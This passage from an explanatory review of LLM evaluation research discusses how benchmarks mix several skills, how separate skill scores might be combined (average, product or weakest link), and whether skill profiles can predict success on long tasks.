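Rating a whole question also avoids one weakness of isolated tests, because the rater can account for the operations being hidden in a story. But a rating from 0 to 5 doesn't directly measure how many steps a task has. If a task with 5 subtractions and a task with 50 got the same ratings, the method would predict the same success rate for both.

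### When one benchmark tests several skills

Benchmark names are a poor guide to the skills their questions require. In Maimon and colleagues' analysis, GPQA and TriviaQA belonged mainly to different factors, although both consist of factual questions. GSM8K was linked to one factor that also included medical and legal questions and to another that included summarizing text accurately.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested this by damaging models on purpose. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities and used them to find the parameters that mattered most for each ability. They then set about 1% of the parameters in one type of layer to zero and measured how far the model's benchmark scores fell. To compare benchmarks, they divided each fall by how far the original score had been above chance:

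impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 77.3% of the math problems in GSM8K. It solved 74.2% after losing the parameters for quantitative reasoning and 73.5% after losing those for recalling details from a passage. Guessing scores zero on GSM8K, so the impacts are the fractions of the original score lost, about 0.04 and 0.05. On this measure, performance on GSM8K depended about as much on recalling details as on quantitative reasoning.

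Most of the ten benchmarks drew on several abilities, and programming benchmarks drew on the most. In a few cases, zeroing the parameters for one ability improved accuracy. Zeroing those for factual knowledge or quantitative reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, by 1 to 2 points, but changes that small could be due to chance. The experiment covered only three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and zeroing parameters may harm more than the intended ability.

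Even so, these results suggest that a "math" score often partly measures combined skills. The score may therefore help predict performance on other short word problems, which need a similar mix of skills. It would be less useful for predicting performance on a task that needs the arithmetic without the reading, or one that needs many more steps.

### Average, product or lowest score?

Anyone who wants to predict success on a combined task from separate scores needs a rule for combining them. The simplest choices are to average the scores, multiply them or take the lowest. They give very different answers:

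| Separate accuracies | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill at 90%, one at 60% | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| 20 skills at 95% | 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 19 skills at 99%, one at 60% | 97% | 50% | 60% |

Averaging skill scores makes sense when strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. If a task needs every skill, the product of the scores is the baseline estimate of the success rate, assuming independent errors, and the lowest score is its upper limit.

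*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared separate and combined scores for 17 models, most of them from 2024. It tested seven abilities (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and working with long texts) and seven pairs of them, such as coding with reasoning. Each ability and each pair had a separate set of 100 prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, using human-graded answers to the same prompt as a guide, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 1 to 100.

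They then looked at the 58 cases in which a model's two separate scores differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of them, or 66%, the combined score was lower than both separate scores. In the other 20, it was between the two but closer to the lower one. Here are four of the 58:

| Model and pair of abilities | Stronger ability | Weaker ability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, reasoning and images | 66.2 | 61.8 | 53.8 |
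| Gemini 1.5 Pro, long texts and coding | 76.5 | 69.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Spanish and reasoning | 70.1 | 63.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, reasoning and tool use | 69.3 | 47.9 | 51.7 |

The lowest score was therefore a better guide than the average, although it was usually still too high. The study's scores can't be used to test the product rule because they measure the quality of answers, so a model that scores 70 doesn't necessarily succeed 70% of the time.

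A bigger problem is that the combined prompts were mostly different from the separate ones. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same but couldn't be sure they had succeeded. Across all the models, scores averaged 65.7 for single abilities and 58.7 for pairs, and some of that 7-point gap may come from harder prompts.

The Spanish pairs allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers made them by translating the English prompts for reasoning or image recognition. In the 29 cases where a model answered both versions, its score fell 19 times and rose 10 times, with an average fall of 1.2 points. This suggests that combining abilities accounts for only part of the 7-point gap, though the fall may also be small because adding Spanish is easier than, say, adding tool use to coding.

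In a follow-up, Zhong and colleagues used written instructions to improve one ability at a time in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Instructions about reasoning raised Haiku's reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered its image score by 1.0, and its score for the two together fell by 3.5. Instructions about images raised its image score by 3.7 points but lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and the combined score rose by 4.6. In nine of the ten cases where one ability improved and the other got worse, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. This supports the idea that the weaker ability matters more. However, the researchers chose the two models with the largest gaps and developed the instructions using results from the same benchmark.

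Each of these prompts combined only two abilities and asked for a single reply, so a rule that works for them could still fail badly on long tasks.

### Predicting success on a long task

No experiment by Arda, Moayeri, Zeng, Tian, Maimon or Zhong and their colleagues directly tests whether a skill profile predicts how often a model will finish a long task. The experiments mostly use separate questions or single requests, and Arda and colleagues list tool use among the gaps in their benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from Skill²-Bench and APIFlow-Bench, but neither used a fitted profile like SkillEval's to predict success on new long tasks.

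Applying SkillEval to long tasks would require more than adding up the skills they need. After Arda and colleagues merged similar labels, the average question needed only 1.5 of the 100 skills. The neural network therefore had few chances to learn how two skills interact, and even fewer to learn how ten or twenty do. Its training data also contained no long runs in which a model could repair an earlier mistake or copy it into later steps.

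To test this directly, researchers would estimate each model's profile from short questions, fix a rule for combining the scores, and then run the models on long tasks not used to choose the rule. They would need to compare predicted success rates with actual ones, because predictions can rank models correctly and still be far off. They should also check whether the profile predicts success better than each model's overall score on the same short questions. On familiar benchmarks, SkillEval's skills added almost nothing to plain subtask averages, so a profile could predict success on long tasks fairly well just because strong models tend to do better at everything.
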